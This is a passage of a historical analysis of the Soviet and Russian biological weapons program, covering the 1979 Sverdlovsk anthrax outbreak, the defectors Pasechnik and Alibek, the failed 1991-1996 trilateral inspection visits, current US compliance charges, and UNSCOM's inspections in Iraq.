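Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, so for more than ten years no outsider could test either account there. Russian journalists were the first to investigate, and in August 1990 the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* blamed an accident at the military site and called for a legislative inquiry. In October 1991 Peter Gumbel, the *Wall Street Journal*'s Moscow bureau chief, interviewed families, hospital workers and doctors and found the Soviet version full of contradictions and falsehoods. Russian President Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. He told President Bush in February 1992 that the American accusation was right, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted the military's responsibility. He gave no further information, and the chairman of his disarmament committee soon said he doubted this explanation.

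Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the epidemic without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government was using to compensate the families. They copied names from gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, read pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, as well as nine survivors or their families. From this evidence they compiled a table of 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. One member of the team, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated patients in 1979 and interpreted at the Moscow meetings in 1986.

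The autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax spores. Russian pathologists who had examined the bodies in 1979 published their findings in 1993, and Meselson explained them to specialists that April in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*.

To find the source, the team worked out where each patient had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They knew the home and workplace of 66 patients. Of these, 57 had spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more had lived in it. Eighteen patients worked at a ceramics factory in the strip.

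Five men seemed not to fit the pattern because they lived and worked in other parts of the city. Their families said that all five had attended reserve classes at an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday, April 2, and the first patient fell ill on April 4. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed wind from that direction. Farther out on the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages, the farthest 50 kilometers away.

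The team did not interview anyone inside Compound 19 and could not explain why no victim was younger than 24. Soviet documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered in one village on March 28, before the supposed leak, but the earliest confirmed animal case dated from April 5. The epidemic's long duration no longer counted against a leak, because old experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness. The remaining gaps do little to support the Soviet account, since infected meat would have had to reach buyers along the path the wind took on a single day.

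The study proved where the anthrax came from, but Meselson and his colleagues wrote that what the site was doing with it remained to be learned. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, an amount that defensive research could have involved. In 1986 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to ten kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure, and Smithson gives about 100 grams. The estimates depend on how many spores it takes to kill a person, which nobody knows precisely, so the 1980 argument that so many deaths proved an illegal quantity was much weaker than it had looked. The amount that escaped through a faulty vent is also weak evidence of how much was in the building.

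The strain of anthrax did not show whether Compound 19 was making weapons either. In 2016 scientists reconstructed its genetic sequence from preserved tissue of two victims, and Judith Miller reported in *anthrax mystery* that it was an "ordinary strain" similar to ones used for vaccines. The evidence that the site was making weapons comes from people in the program. Ken Alibek told the American documentary series Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and he described the site's work as industrial production. Russian officers have continued to deny this account. In 1998 one general said he had used a computer to model three explanations: an accident at the institute, a natural epidemic, and sabotage meant to discredit the institute. He said sabotage had scored highest.

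### Suspicion without a charge

In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was skeptical about biological weapons, and President Nixon drew on that analysis when he decided to give up the American ones. After Sverdlovsk, intelligence agencies paid more attention. Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, told Frontline (*Dr. Christopher Davis*) that by the mid-to-late 1980s his colleagues were firmly convinced that a large secret program existed. He said they knew its outline and a few specifics, but had no detail about the weapons.

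Smithson notes that biological weapons sites have few distinctive external features, so a satellite can show a new group of laboratories with a high fence but not what happens in them. Intercepted messages and émigrés' stories filled some of the gaps, but a government that denied everything could dismiss each item separately.

The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but no leader demanded access to particular buildings and no government took the matter to the Security Council. The Carter administration asked for confidential talks between medical experts in March 1980, found the Soviet replies unsatisfactory and began consulting the British that August. Around 1982, State Department lawyers examined how to make the charge formally. The Reagan administration repeated the accusation for years, and in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency published a 36-page pamphlet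 arguing that the Soviet effort was far larger than peaceful or protective work could justify. Soviet diplomats replied that the accusers were harming the treaty.

This was partly because the available evidence pointed strongly to one military site, where Moscow could claim to be working on vaccines, and much less clearly to the civilian institutes. Governments had to be sure before formally accusing a nuclear superpower, and Davis recalled that academic critics "poured a lot of cold water" on the intelligence agencies' claims. Many people had stopped trusting the agencies on this subject after yellow rain.

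### Vladimir Pasechnik

In 1974 a general offered Pasechnik a new laboratory in Leningrad, the best staff available and as much money as he needed to buy Western equipment. He believed the work was civilian. In the early 1980s, once the institute was running, he realized that it belonged to a weapons program, and he later told the British that thinking about it kept him awake. When his superiors let him travel abroad for the first time, in 1989, to sign a contract for laboratory equipment in France, he went to the British embassy in Paris instead.

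Sources disagree about the month. Davis, who helped debrief him, remembered him arriving in Britain in the autumn. The Spectator (1993), which first named him in the British press, wrote "late in 1989". Some accounts give October and others put the trip in the summer. The British government did not let him speak publicly until 1993.

He told the British that the laboratories at Leningrad, Obolensk, Koltsovo and elsewhere belonged to one secret network with a military purpose. He also said that part of the program was strategic, meaning it could decide a war by attacking an enemy's population. Davis was dismayed when he read the first message about this, because analysts had until then debated whether any Soviet program was meant only for the battlefield. The debriefing lasted several months and involved specialists from several fields.

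Pasechnik knew only part of the program. He ran one institute in a system that kept institutes ignorant of one another, and he had not worked at the military sites. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* puts the network he described at "several thousand" scientists and technicians, whereas later estimates of Biopreparat's whole weapons staff start at 30,000. The two figures may count different people, but as an institute director in Leningrad he would not have known the total anyway.

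Pasechnik's information persuaded leaders because it was specific. Analysts had been able to say that the Soviet Union probably had a program, but he could explain what a particular building was for, who worked in it and what the staff would tell visitors. In April 1990 President Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher authorized a formal protest, and their ambassadors delivered it to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow in mid-May, fifteen years after the treaty took effect. The two governments kept the protest out of the newspapers and asked for a quiet settlement, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev.

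Pasechnik gave the British and Americans enough confidence to accuse the Soviet government and ask to see named places, but he did not prove the case the way Meselson's map proved the source of the anthrax. The Soviet government denied what he said, and the two countries had no document from him that would have forced an admission.

### Ken Alibek

Alibek, a military doctor and colonel, knew much more. He had directed the large production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and became Biopreparat's first deputy director in 1988, with access to information about the whole program. He had believed that the Americans had one too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. He resigned a few weeks later and reached the United States in October 1992.

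By then Yeltsin had already admitted the violation, so Alibek mainly added detail about the plants, the chain of command, and the targets that planners had in mind. *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reported that Alibek confirmed Pasechnik's description of Biopreparat. Their agreement is good evidence, but it would be stronger if one of them had come from the Ministry of Defense, because two officials of one agency may share mistaken beliefs about the rest of the state.

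American officials could also compare their accounts with those of other informants. A memorandum in the State Department's files from September 1992, a month before Alibek arrived, summarizes what its author had gathered over several years from former Soviet citizens who had worked in the program. They too described a decision in the early 1970s to use genetic engineering and to move weapons research into civilian institutions under Biopreparat. Another informant from Pasechnik's old institute also came forward that year.

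Alibek's numbers were harder to check. Smithson writes that the CIA and the Defense Department thought he exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could or did produce in a year. In 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent, an American team entered Stepnogorsk and found a plant with a production capacity in the hundreds of tons. Such visits support his claims about capacity but do not show how much any plant actually made, since most of this capacity was to be used only on a wartime order.

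Alibek's best-known disputed claim is that planners chose the SS-18, a long-range missile, to carry biological weapons in 1988. American intelligence agencies do not believe that a biological version of the missile existed, and the claim does not appear in his debriefings. Others date the project to the 1970s and say that it stalled. Davis, however, spoke of a biological warhead on such a missile as a real achievement, so specialists with access to secret evidence disagree. Alibek also described highly experimental research that Davis placed "right at the edge" of what the program was attempting.

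Alibek seems to have been most reliable about places he had run and less reliable about subjects further from his own experience. He was not posted at Sverdlovsk in 1979, so his account of the filter is secondhand, though other people from the program told the same story. Before the 2003 war he said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but he had no inside knowledge of Iraq and was wrong. He also earned his living in the United States as a consultant on biological defense, so he had a professional interest in people taking the threat seriously. None of this discredits what he said about Stepnogorsk, but it is a reason to judge each of a defector's claims separately. Governments that failed to do this were later misled by a false informant on Iraq.

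### Why so few people spoke

No senior scientist from the program reached the West until 1989. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, but far fewer could have exposed it. If the share of employees with the F clearance at Vector was typical of Biopreparat's weapons staff, only about two hundred of that staff officially knew the program's purpose. Others guessed it but had no evidence.

People who knew about the program had signed secrecy agreements at every level of clearance, and the KGB watched them constantly. Very few could travel abroad. Censors read everything before publication and had staff even in the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Defense. The Ministry of Justice had special judges and lawyers for cases involving weapons facilities. A scientist who wanted to report an illegal program would have had to go to the same government that ran it.

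Some scientists may not have wanted to expose the program. Those who believed the KGB's briefings about an American program had less reason to think they were taking part in a crime. The top staff also stood to lose their privileges and their families' safety.

People talked when the risk was lower. In 1979 and 1980, doctors and émigrés passed on what they had heard, but they were too far from the program to know its purpose. The Sverdlovsk pathologists published their autopsy findings in 1993, after the Soviet Union dissolved. Pasechnik spent about a year planning his escape and defected on the first foreign trip his superiors allowed him. Alibek stayed until the Soviet Union had dissolved.

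## The visits of 1991 to 1994 and why they stopped

The Soviet government denied the charge that Britain and the United States brought to Moscow in May 1990, but later that year Gorbachev invited both countries, without conditions, to send specialists to Biopreparat's institutes. By the time officials met late in 1990 to arrange the details, however, the Soviet side expected return visits to Western sites.

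Most of what outsiders know about the visits comes from David Kelly's 2002 chapter. Kelly headed microbiology at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defense laboratory, when the visits began. The official reports went only to London and Washington and were still secret when he wrote, so readers must rely on the memory and judgment of one British official. He criticized his own side as well as the Russians, and the published diplomatic texts agree with his account in most respects.

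### Four institutes in January 1991

Before the team could travel, the two sides had to agree on how many sites it would see, how long it could stay, what counted as part of a site, what it could record and which vaccinations its members needed. The hosts also had to describe each site in outline. Some of this was unavoidable, since nobody can safely enter a laboratory that works on plague without preparation. But the talks were slow, and they also fixed exactly which institutes the team would visit. The Soviet authorities used the time to clean up and prepare new cover stories.

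The team was limited to 15 people, including interpreters and support staff. It combined diplomats, scientists and intelligence specialists, who had little experience checking compliance with arms control agreements. Hardly anyone had such experience with biological weapons. The only precedent Kelly mentions is a series of visits that the Western European Union, a defense alliance, made to West German sites in the 1950s and 1960s.

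In January 1991 the team went to the institutes at Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. Pasechnik knew all four well and had given recent information about them, so the visitors could compare their hosts' statements with his. But the team could learn only so much, because it saw only places that one defector had described, and none of them was a military site.

At Obolensk the hosts refused to open parts of the main research building, including the plague laboratories and some test chambers, citing quarantine rules. Kelly calls this reason spurious, but visitors in the corridor could not disprove it because such laboratories do have quarantine rules. The two sides also argued over access to another chamber. According to Kelly, the officials knew that a closer look would reveal evidence of weapons work. He could not have seen this for himself, but he may have heard it from Ken Alibek,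 who was on the Soviet side during the visits and confirmed the deception after he reached the United States. The team did see very large fermenters, and they were clean.

The most serious incident of the trip occurred at Koltsovo, where a technical employee admitted that the institute was doing research on smallpox and senior officials then contradicted the employee. Smallpox no longer existed in nature, and only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to hold the virus. The officials could not properly explain why it was at Koltsovo, or account for the work in one of the test chambers.

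Pasechnik had run the Leningrad institute, so the visitors knew more about it than about any other. Their hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the grinding machines were for salt, and also gave a false account of the institute's work on plague.

Explanations like these are hard to disprove on the spot. A visitor who doubts that a machine grinds salt can ask to see the orders, the invoices and the salt, but the team could not work with documents, and the hosts disputed its requests to take samples. Conversations were stiff, and the schedule left no time to pursue any question in detail. Pasechnik's information gave the visitors good reason to think an explanation was unlikely, but they never saw the files that would have settled the matter.

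### The Soviet visit to the United States

In October 1991 officials met in Moscow to arrange the return visit. The Soviet side could have asked to see British sites but chose only American ones. Three had contributed to the American weapons program before President Nixon ended it in 1969: Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The fourth was a government contractor in Swiftwater, Pennsylvania, that made vaccines for the armed forces.

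A Soviet team toured the four sites that December, with a few British observers. It saw a good deal of evidence of a weapons program. Pine Bluff still had old storage bunkers, fermenters and weapon-filling lines, though the bunkers and filling lines were falling apart. Fort Detrick's test chambers were partly dismantled, but the site could still produce agents on a small scale. The outdoor test ranges at Dugway were in working order because the Army had used them for defensive work around the time of the 1991 Gulf War.

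The Soviet side concluded that the United States had mothballed its program, keeping the equipment ready for later use. Kelly regards this as an obvious attempt to answer the Western charge with a matching one. The accusation had some plausibility on its face, particularly to officials whose own country kept factories waiting for a wartime order. A visitor who sees an old fermenter for an hour may not be able to tell whether it has been abandoned or kept in reserve. But the poor condition of the buildings was evidence against the accusation, since a government that planned to use its bunkers again would presumably have kept them in repair. The Army's destruction of its stocks in front of reporters was also evidence against it.

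The tour had convinced Alibek that the American program was over, but his government still accused the United States of continuing it, so the accusation is weak evidence about what the visit could prove.

Neither side was satisfied with the exchange. Officials on both sides put more effort into protecting commercial and military secrets than into answering the questions that had prompted the visits. Kelly thought the process needed formal rules to keep it from collapsing, especially after the Soviet Union dissolved and the British and Americans had to deal with a new Russian government.

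### The Trilateral Statement

That government was at first much more forthcoming. President Yeltsin admitted the violation early in 1992, and on April 11 he issued a decree outlawing any biological program that breached the treaty. But that summer another informant told the British and Americans that the institute in St. Petersburg, formerly Leningrad, was still doing forbidden work. On August 22 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the American deputy secretary of state, protested to Moscow. Senior officials of the three countries met there on September 10 and 11, and on September 14 the governments published the Trilateral Statement.

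The text appears in full in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). It opens with Russia's claims that it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its test site. Russia also said it had cut the staff of its military biological programs by 50 percent and their research funding by 30 percent, and had dissolved the Defense Ministry department that ran the offensive program. The statement gave no starting figures for the staff or the budget, so nobody could have checked the percentages, and it did not explain what the remaining staff were doing.

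Russia then agreed that the British and Americans could visit any non-military biological site at any time. The visitors would have "unrestricted access" and could take samples, interview staff, and record audio and video, provided they respected commercial secrets. Russia would provide information on request about what it had dismantled, and more detail about its yearly declaration on past programs. After the first visits to Russia, Russian teams would make comparable visits to American and British sites.

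Russia did not agree to open its military sites. The three governments left these to a working group, which was to discuss reciprocal visits with the same rights of access and sampling. This was the most important part of the document because the core of the program was in the Defense Ministry's own institutes.

The published text lists nine subjects for such groups, while Kelly counts six groups because he combines the first four subjects. His first group was to deal with visits, ways of monitoring compliance and how to test them. It would also examine buildings and equipment in all three countries for capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose. The other groups were to consider joint work on biological defense, the conversion of weapons plants to civilian use, a confidential exchange of information about past programs, regular reports to parliaments and the public, and long-term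 exchanges of scientists. Examining excess capacity was promising because the Soviet Union had prepared for wartime production by keeping capacity idle. But the talks soon centered on procedures for visiting military sites, and the three governments carried out almost nothing else on the list apart from visits to non-military sites.

### Notice and managed access

The visits were to come in rounds of four, with 24 hours' notice for each. That time had to cover travel across Russia or the United States, so a facility had almost no warning of a visit. In practice, the visitors often gave notice on a Friday for the following Monday. When they announced a visit, and again when they arrived, they had to hand over a formal "expression of concern" listing what they thought did not comply with the treaty. The list gave the visit a focus, but it also let the hosts see which questions to prepare for.

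By May 12, 1993, eight months after Russia had agreed to unrestricted access, the three governments' working group on visits had agreed on further rules that restricted access to protect commercial secrets. The hosts had to brief the visitors on the site's current work and products and provide staff who had permission to discuss its past. In return, the visitors accepted limits on recording and sampling. Under this approach, called managed access, a host may shield secrets as long as it answers the inspectors' questions in some other way.

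Managed access, which lets a host hide sensitive things from visitors, is a reasonable idea. A company that covers a control panel to protect a trade secret can still show visitors the product, the sales records and the waste. Managed access works only if the host willingly supplies that other evidence. In Kelly's judgment, it failed in Russia for this reason. Visitors who could not see a room had to rely on the description given by their hosts, whom they no longer believed. He warns that a host who abuses the rules creates more suspicion than there was before.

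Even short notice affected the two sides differently. The Russian sites were government facilities that had long known foreigners might come, and Kelly thought they were clearly prepared. The private American companies that received Russian teams had no such preparation, so they came closer to being inspected by surprise than the Russian sites that had prompted the visits.

### The inquiry in St. Petersburg

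The first event under the statement was a Russian investigation of the St. Petersburg institute. Yeltsin had ordered it and invited British and American experts to join, and Russia promised to publish the report. A commission of senior Russian academics met from November 18 to 21, 1992. Officials from Biopreparat and from the health and defense ministries also attended.

The academics who were supposed to conduct the inquiry mostly watched, as did the officials, while the British and American observers asked the questions. The commission found that the institute was currently doing nothing improper. The observers were frustrated by how superficial the inquiry had been and by the kind of work still going on there.

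Russia's inquiry into its own institute could have been valuable, because its investigators could have demanded files and questioned staff under Russian law. As far as Kelly's account shows, the commission did neither. The academics on it would have had to challenge the ministries that employed the institute's directors and controlled its records, and there is no sign that anyone with power wanted them to.

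### What counts as one site

British and American teams made four visits under the statement. In October 1993 they went to a veterinary virology institute at Pokrov, east of Moscow, and to the plant at Berdsk in Siberia. In January 1994 they visited the plant at Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. The January visits came just before a summit between President Clinton and Yeltsin, and the teams mainly looked for signs of change, such as dismantled equipment or rooms with a new use.

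The two sides argued over what counted as a site. The visitors could choose only four, and at Berdsk and Omutninsk the plant shared its grounds with other organizations that also worried them. A site could have meant the whole compound, or all the facilities that worked together, but the legal definition prevailed. Each organization counted as a separate site, so the teams could not properly explore the buildings next door. At Pokrov the hosts denied that the facility was connected with a related research institute. The Russians would open neighboring facilities only if the visitors gave up other sites in exchange.

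This legal dispute determined how much the teams could learn. Because the state owned every organization on the compound, the government could decide where one ended and the next began. A plant might look harmless if its storage building or source of cultures legally belonged to another organization.

Despite these limits, the visits to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk produced some of the best physical evidence of the whole process. All three sites showed signs of weapons-related activity after 1975, the year the treaty took effect. The teams found large production halls reinforced against attack, safety equipment far beyond what the current work required, and space for weapons-filling lines. These features were much harder to explain innocently than a fermenter, since a civilian plant that makes medicines does not need to survive a bombing raid.

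However, features like these are better evidence about the past than about the present. A reinforced hall remains after the state has given up the plan it was built for. At Obolensk the teams found that staff had dismantled some equipment, but Kelly attributes the institute's conversion to legitimate work to Russia's economic collapse, not to arms control. An institute that converted for lack of money might return to its old work if its funding recovered.

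### Pfizer, Plum Island and Evans Medical

Russian teams made their own visits in February and March 1994. They chose two Pfizer sites, in Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut. They also went to the Department of Agriculture's animal disease center on Plum Island, New York, and to Evans Medical, a company in Liverpool.

Vigo was a reasonable choice, because the United States had equipped the plant during the Second World War to grow anthrax on a large scale and fill weapons with it. The Russians could see that the plant had once had that capacity, and that the remains dated from the 1940s and had long since fallen into ruin. The ruins were left standing because of the cost of demolition. Decades of neglect are hard to fake, so the decay at Vigo was probably the clearest evidence either side offered of an abandoned program.

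The visit to Groton followed a week later. Both Pfizer visits took place on 48 hours' notice. The company was so worried about its commercial secrets that it agreed to the visits only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought they were uncomfortable but unlikely to harm Pfizer's business. News of the visits alarmed other American drug companies, and the industry later lobbied against inspections under the treaty.

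At Evans Medical, the Russians suspected that the company was making anthrax. In fact it had packaged anthrax vaccine, made by another agency, for British troops in the Gulf War, but had since stopped. Advisers from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence helped the company prepare. According to Kelly, it dealt comfortably with the requests for access and showed that it had never done anything the treaty forbids.

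Kelly was a British official, and he does not report what the Russian visitors concluded. Still, the case suggests that an innocent site can make a strong case for itself when it has willing managers, a simple explanation and records to support it. The suspicion at Liverpool also concerned one product with a known customer. An institute with hundreds of staff and several research programs would find it much harder to show that no program had a hostile purpose.

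### Why the process stopped

By the spring of 1994, each side had made eight visits. The British and Americans had seen seven of the Soviet program's dozens of facilities, one of them twice. The three governments then turned from visits to meetings.

The Americans, British and Russians met in London from April 26 to 28, 1994, and discussed the visits so far, current Russian activities, access to military sites, and rules for future visits, called the Rules of the Road. The proposed rules limited each visit to two days, kept the narrow definition of a site and required both sides to agree on a visit's objectives beforehand. Kelly saw these rules as an early indication of how far Russia was willing to cooperate. The Americans and British also gave a confidential account of their past weapons programs, but the Russians did not give one in return.

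They did so at the next meeting, in Moscow on October 11 and 12, but their presentation fell well short of what the others expected. The agenda had also grown to include the funding of Biopreparat, the definition of a military biological facility, and access to sites that any of the three states ran in other countries. In November a member of the British Parliament asked what talks the defense secretary had held about ending Russian production of biological weapons. Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament, records the minister's one-sentence reply that discussions were under way "with the intention of establishing confidence in Russian compliance". More than two years after the statement, the government could not say it had that confidence.

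Diplomats from the three countries met again in London in October 1995, at an event for the fiftieth anniversary of the United Nations. They added sites that had been active before 1975 to the list of unresolved issues and made no other progress. The process ended with an April 1996 letter from Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, to Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, which Christopher never answered.

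Russia's refusal to open its military institutes was probably the most important cause of the failure. Even perfect rules for visiting civilian plants would have left the Defense Ministry's part of the program unexamined, and the British and Americans had good reason to think the weapons had been there. Russia also gave an incomplete account of what the Soviet Union had built, so the visitors could not tell what was missing, and every new discovery cast doubt on the rest of the account.

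The Russian officials in charge had little reason to provide such a list. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that many of the officers who had run the Soviet program went on to control both Russia's biological defense program and the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. Many senior directors of Biopreparat's institutes also kept their jobs. Yeltsin had to rely on these officials both to end the program and to tell him whether they had.

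Reciprocity caused a different problem. Britain and the United States wanted a challenge inspection, which one side demands because of a specific suspicion, so the other side has no natural equivalent. The Soviet side turned it into an exchange of visits, which helped it shift attention to Western sites. The two sides never settled whether Russia would receive as many visits as Britain and the United States combined or only as many as each of them. Either way, the Western governments had questions about far more sites in Russia than Russia had about sites in the West, so an equal exchange would have ended long before they had seen enough.

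Kelly thinks tougher negotiators might have avoided this, but he concedes that reciprocity kept the process going. Institute directors who had spent their careers in closed facilities now had to let foreigners in, and the promise of a return visit probably made it easier for Moscow to win their consent. It is hard to see how the Western governments could have refused reciprocity. A great power that has just admitted breaking a treaty may accept inspection as part of an exchange even if it would reject it as a punishment.

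Political attention also faded in the West. Washington and London had other business with Russia in the mid-1990s, some of it more likely to succeed, and officials had to choose which disputes to raise with a weak and unpredictable government. Kelly blames a lack of collective resolve. Russia had obstructed the process for years, but the correspondence ended because the American government did not answer the letter, which supports his view.

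### Kelly's verdict

Kelly concluded that the visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites they covered, and that this gave good reason to trust him about the others. The visits also produced evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty from 1975 to 1991, but no single find ruled out every innocent explanation. The visits also did not show whether Russia had stopped.

Kelly argues plausibly that the visits had a political effect. He credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's admission in 1992 and Russia's decision to give up the right to retaliate in kind against a biological attack, which the Soviet Union had reserved under the Geneva Protocol. But Yeltsin made the admission months before the Trilateral Statement, so only the earlier visits and the diplomatic pressure could have influenced it. He also had his own reasons for exposing what his Soviet predecessors had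 done. Kelly says the changes at Obolensk, Berdsk and Omutninsk may not have been entirely due to the visits.

Because the Russians did not give a full account, the teams relied throughout on defectors' reports and satellite photographs to choose sites, plan their questions and judge the answers. Alibek's information was especially useful in the later visits. A team without this intelligence would have seen the same test chambers in Leningrad and might well have accepted the story about agriculture. The visits were therefore not an entirely independent test of the defectors' claims, because visitors who expect to find a weapons program tend to interpret ambiguous equipment as part of one.

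Kelly saw this problem. He wrote that political views and other intelligence influenced the technical assessments, and that Western specialists disagreed widely about what the visits meant. Some thought the Russian program was still running, others that it was dormant, and others that Russia could no longer revive it. A government would respond differently to each of these conclusions.

As a remedy, he favored a complete account of the past from the state itself, preferably written and confidential. The treaty's yearly declarations cover only research and development since 1946, which is too little to judge how large a program was or what it achieved. A full account would give inspectors specific claims to check. A dishonest government would risk being caught, since inspectors could compare each detail with what defectors had said.

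He also wanted inspectors to have clear technical objectives, and any follow-up teams to be larger and have a wider range of skills. He served in Iraq as a senior adviser to the UN inspectors, whose rights were much stronger. Later contacts with Russia built some trust, but he found that they rarely revealed much about the past. These contacts included military and commercial exchanges and programs that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 2002 he doubted that any inspection procedure yet devised could show whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good. He thought Russia would have to show this itself by making a full admission.

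### The charges today

In its yearly report on arms control agreements, the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program and is violating Articles I and II of the Biological Weapons Convention. The department says that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program, and that the current program could produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes.

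The department's public evidence comes mostly from Russian construction and gaps in Russia's declarations. Russia has spent millions of dollars renovating the military institute at Sergiyev Posad, which worked on viral weapons in Soviet times, and the renovation continued in 2024. Russia's yearly declarations have never mentioned any of the Defense Ministry's sites and have repeatedly reported "nothing new to declare" about defensive research. The department also cites the Russian law against disclosing the old program. It reported no talks with Russia on the subject in 2024, though the United States imposed sanctions that May on Russian institutes and companies it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

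None of this proves a current program. A country may renovate a virology institute for defense, and Russia has hidden a lot of legal work as well as illegal work. The department defines a biological warfare program as an effort aimed at weapons that a country's leaders have approved, so its finding is a claim about intentions. It is just as firm about North Korea but more cautious about Iran and China. On Iran, it admits difficulty telling permitted research from forbidden research, and on China, it says it lacks the information to judge whether Beijing destroyed its old program. The firmer judgment on Russia presumably rests on secret evidence, which the department says it may provide at a higher classification. Outsiders can't weigh that evidence, just as they couldn't weigh the intelligence on Sverdlovsk in the 1980s.

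Even a single death can now raise the old suspicions. In October 2026 the United States warned Russia that it was breaching its international health obligations by withholding details about a deceased worker from a Siberian plague research center, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026), which quoted the *Wall Street Journal*. The warning concerned health rules and did not accuse Russia of violating the weapons treaty.

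Russia has answered with accusations of its own, as the Soviet Union did after its tour of American sites in 1991. The most formal was its 2022 complaint about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025) reports that scholars and diplomats dismissed the complaint as false. In June 2026 a Russian general said newly declassified American documents supported the charge because they included a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and Ebola (Xinhua, *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs*, 2026). Ukraine's Foreign Ministry rejected the accusations as baseless (Ukrinform, *FM comments on latest claims about “US-funded biolaboratories” in Ukraine*). Public health laboratories also study dangerous microbes, so such a map does not show a weapons program.

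In May 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany, too, of running a military biological program in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* adds that Germany had, for the first time in forty years, failed to submit its yearly declaration, and that this reinforced the suspicion. A missing declaration is even weaker evidence than a renovated laboratory, but without inspections governments have little other evidence. The think tank warns that the treaty is becoming a forum for political accusations.

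Russia denies the American charge and, according to NTI, says it has no stockpile and does no illegal development or production. When an earlier American report said that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive program, RFE/RL reported that the Foreign Ministry responded the next day that Russia strictly observes the treaty. After the April 2021 report, the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the report lacked any conclusive evidence and called it "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. She was right that the public reports contain no conclusive evidence, but Russia could answer the charge more convincingly by opening its three military institutes to inspectors.

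## Iraq, where inspectors had far stronger rights

The visits to Russia may have failed because the visitors' rights were too weak, or because it is hard to tell what biological work is for, whatever rights an inspector has. Iraq helps to separate these explanations because UN inspectors there had much stronger powers and, in the same years, were looking for a similar program behind a similar civilian cover.

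Iraq was also an easier case than the Soviet Union because its program was much smaller. Smithson estimates that about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians worked on Iraq's biological weapons, compared with some 65,000 people in the Soviet program. Iraq's program probably cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN's second inspection body for Iraq. If strong inspection rights could not settle the question in Iraq, they probably would not have settled it in Russia.

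### What UNSCOM could do

A US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait early in 1991, and that April the Security Council set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, the laboratories and factories behind them, and its longer-range missiles. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. UNSCOM described the procedure in one of its last reports, circulated by the UN as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). Iraq would disclose everything, UNSCOM would verify the disclosure, and inspectors would supervise the destruction of whatever the Council had forbidden. The burden of proof was on Iraq. Sanctions and an oil embargo stayed in force in the meantime, which gave Iraq a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors.

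UNSCOM could choose sites itself, including military ones, and arrive without notice. Its inspectors could take samples, read a site's records, interview the staff, tag equipment and install cameras. By October 1995 they were monitoring 79 biological sites, including 35 research and university sites and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. In the previous six months the biological team had made more than 150 inspections or visits, over 20 of them to a single plant, Al Hakam. By comparison, the British and American teams visited seven places in Russia in three years.

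### The legend of Al Hakam

Iraq built Al Hakam in 1988 and said the plant had always been meant to make single-cell protein, an animal feed made of dried microbes. It separately admitted to a small military research program at another site, which it said had ten staff, had produced ten research papers and had ended in 1990. The Iraqi program therefore had two cover stories, one civilian and one defensive, as Biopreparat's institutes did.

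UN inspectors had been inside Al Hakam by the autumn of 1991, but they took almost four years to establish its purpose. In April 1995, UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) set out why Iraq's cover story of a feed plant did not fit. The original design had costly safety features that a feed plant does not need, including elaborate air filters on a building that supposedly housed animals for feeding. The layout and security suited a military site. Iraq said it had planned one of the world's largest plants of this kind, yet it could not produce any public announcement of the project, and no foreign contractor had visited. It had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, naming a different site and organization as the buyer. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of the laboratory building, officials said the page was missing.

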